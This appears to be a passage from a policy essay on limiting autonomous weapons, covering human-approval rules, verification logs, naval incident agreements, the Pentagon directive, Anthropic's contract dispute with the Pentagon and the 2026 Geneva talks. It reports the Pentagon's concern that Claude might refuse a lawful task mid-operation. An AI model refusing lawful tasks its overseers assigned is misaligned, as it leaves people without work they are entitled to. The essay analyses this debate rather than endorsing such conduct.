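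Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally require a person to approve every shot. This rule would stop a machine from starting a fight by itself, but only if that person had time to think. If one operator supervises 50 drones, and each sends a request to fire every ten minutes, the operator receives 300 requests an hour and has 12 seconds for each. An operator who trusts the software will approve nearly all of them.

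Other limits don't depend on a person monitoring the weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, lists several. Under the draft, states should limit which types of target a weapon can attack autonomously, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during use.

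A time limit could prevent many accidental attacks. In the earlier illustration of 100 machines on patrol, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a month was about 95%. If the machines could choose their own targets for only a tenth of that time, the chance would fall to about 26%. An area limit also helps if it keeps the machines out of busy shipping lanes.

Verification is much harder, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for approval. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each weapon would record who approved an attack and what that person could see. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. If someone later questioned the attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the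 code, so it could not secretly replace the original. The method would not reveal an attack for which the state had never submitted a code.

Requiring human approval is the greatest handicap where heavy jamming can cut the link to the operator. It would also endanger a warship with a missile approaching, so many proposals exempt defences against incoming munitions. Limits on operating time and area would barely affect short-range drones but would greatly restrict submarines on long patrols.

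### Hotlines and incident agreements

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the number or quality of either side's weapons, which is partly why both navies could accept it.

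Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It might require uncrewed boats to stay a fixed distance from crewed ships, or countries to give notice before a swarm exercises near a border. Rivals could check compliance by watching what the machines did, without reading their software. Navies would give up only manoeuvres that are dangerous in peacetime.

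A captain who broke the 1972 rules knew it and could face punishment. A machine follows them only if its software recognises the situation, so the agreement would depend on the same recognition that fails in an accident. Governments may also break good rules. Dangerous interceptions continued after the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015.

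A hotline helps after the first shots. In the earlier example, a fatal shot in a crisis looked about 86% likely to be deliberate. Suppose the weapon's owner would call at once to explain after 90% of real malfunctions, but would also call as a bluff after 20% of deliberate attacks. A call would then lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 58%. That might be enough to delay a counter-attack, but not to settle whether the attack was deliberate. The call would come too late to stop swarms that fight for two minutes, but it could still influence the generals' next decisions.

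Crisis hotlines between governments also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The balloon had no crew and nobody died, so it should have been easy to talk.

### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input.

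These requirements address the fourth link by reducing errors. They bind only the United States, which can change them at any time. President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed by the end of September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is still the version to use.

Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude language models, tried to impose a stricter limit. While negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, it wanted safeguards against the use of its models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted AI contractors to accept all lawful uses. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

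The company argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that private firms should not constrain military action, and that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Both arguments have some merit, because an elected government is accountable for its wars in a way that a software supplier is not, but the supplier may know better than its customer how often its product fails.

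The courts have split over the label. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but could not punish Anthropic for its refusal. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in the California case deals with sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case covers anyone who could disrupt the technology,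 whatever their motive.

Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons should exist, and Anthropic's refusal probably did little to delay them. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's national security chief said the company would supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons. This technical limit is sensible because a drone that loses its link can't reach the cloud. But drones mostly use small recognition networks that many other firms make and that run on cheap onboard chips. A model in the cloud could also pick targets in advance for a drone to attack.

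Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would also no longer apply once the models became reliable, which is when Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the political danger to be greatest. A refusal by AI companies would matter more if armies needed large general-purpose models to build machines that could hold a town without soldiers.

### The Geneva talks

The expert group in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report sets out elements for a future instrument. Its working description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, as the chair explained in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. A drone that normally waits for approval therefore counts if it can select and attack targets without approval. Like the Pentagon's directive, the group distinguishes between picking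 out a particular enemy formation and naming a type of target.

To reach consensus, the group dropped much of what many states wanted. Brazil complained that the final text no longer mentioned the need for reliable and predictable weapons or for a traceable record of their use. Brazil also objected that the text lacked the December 2025 draft's clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France noted that the group had not settled how far a weapon may change its own mission. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations had removed a requirement for a person to check AI-preselected targets before a strike.

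The convention's review conference ran from 16 November to the early morning of the 21st. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. Supporters of a treaty wanted to finish within a year, while the United States suggested five, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The conference settled on two years, and A News reports that the experts may recommend whether the resulting instrument should be binding.

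All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia spent the week delaying the talks, first by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had not acted in good faith but that the Americans had looked for a compromise. The same article lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, though France was also seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

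In the autumn of 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

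A year earlier, the Assembly had demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. This rule would do most to keep a fast exchange between machines from ending in nuclear war. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the states the rule most concerns, all voted against it.

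### The case for a treaty and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) argues that users are unlikely to know whom or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. Campaigners fear delay because a ban gets harder to agree on once armies depend on a weapon.

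Russia's delegation told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It claimed that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians and wanted each state to decide how people should control them. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions. Turkey stated for the record that references to human control should not mean constant direct control.

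Singapore argued more convincingly that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed outside it. The ban on cluster munitions supports this. Its backers negotiated it outside the Geneva convention in 2008, and more than 100 states have joined, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. A treaty can still restrain its members and make a weapon disreputable, but it does not protect people from states that have not joined.

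Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one. President Zelensky called for global rules on AI in weapons at the General Assembly in September 2025, but he said in the same speech that weapons decide who survives. Ukraine is short of soldiers and under attack, so it has good reason to want limits on Russia's autonomous weapons and to reject limits on its own unless Russia accepts them too.

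In 2025, Ukraine moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave too. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come under the same strain if Russia refused to join it.

China was also open to a protocol. In 2022 it told the expert group that it considered only weapons with several extreme features at once unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few militaries would buy such a weapon anyway, so a protocol may commit China to very little.

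### What the draft rules leave out

The December 2025 draft deals almost entirely with how a war is fought once it has begun. The table compares the draft with the four links.

| Link | What the draft contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers | Nothing | Any minimum human presence on the battlefield |
| Force becomes politically cheaper | Nothing direct; investigations of unlawful attacks could embarrass a government | Public reports on deployment; approval by a legislature |
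| Small conflicts multiply | Nothing | Any limit on sending machines into disputed areas in peacetime |
| Conflicts escalate beyond control | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; deactivation; measures against automation bias | Hotlines, incident agreements, and rules for what happens when two sides' machines meet |

The gaps exist because the proposed rules fall under international humanitarian law, which regulates how armies fight, regardless of who started the war or why. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, and it already forbids aggression by any means. The expert group had no mandate to address the electoral consequences of war for governments. The chair's summary of the September report covers the definition, the prohibitions, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not the decision to go to war.

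The Red Cross proposal would affect the first link, though it isn't designed to. If autonomous weapons were not allowed to target people, they could not do much of what infantry does, and an invader would still need soldiers. But the invader could keep most of its people out of danger without breaking the treaty by using remotely operated robots, which Ukraine already uses.

Successful rules might make force politically easier to use. In surveys, doubts about a weapon's legality and accuracy lower public support. A weapon that had passed a legal review, hit the wrong target less often and met an international standard would not raise those doubts. It would probably kill fewer civilians in each attack, but a government would also find its use easier to defend in an election.
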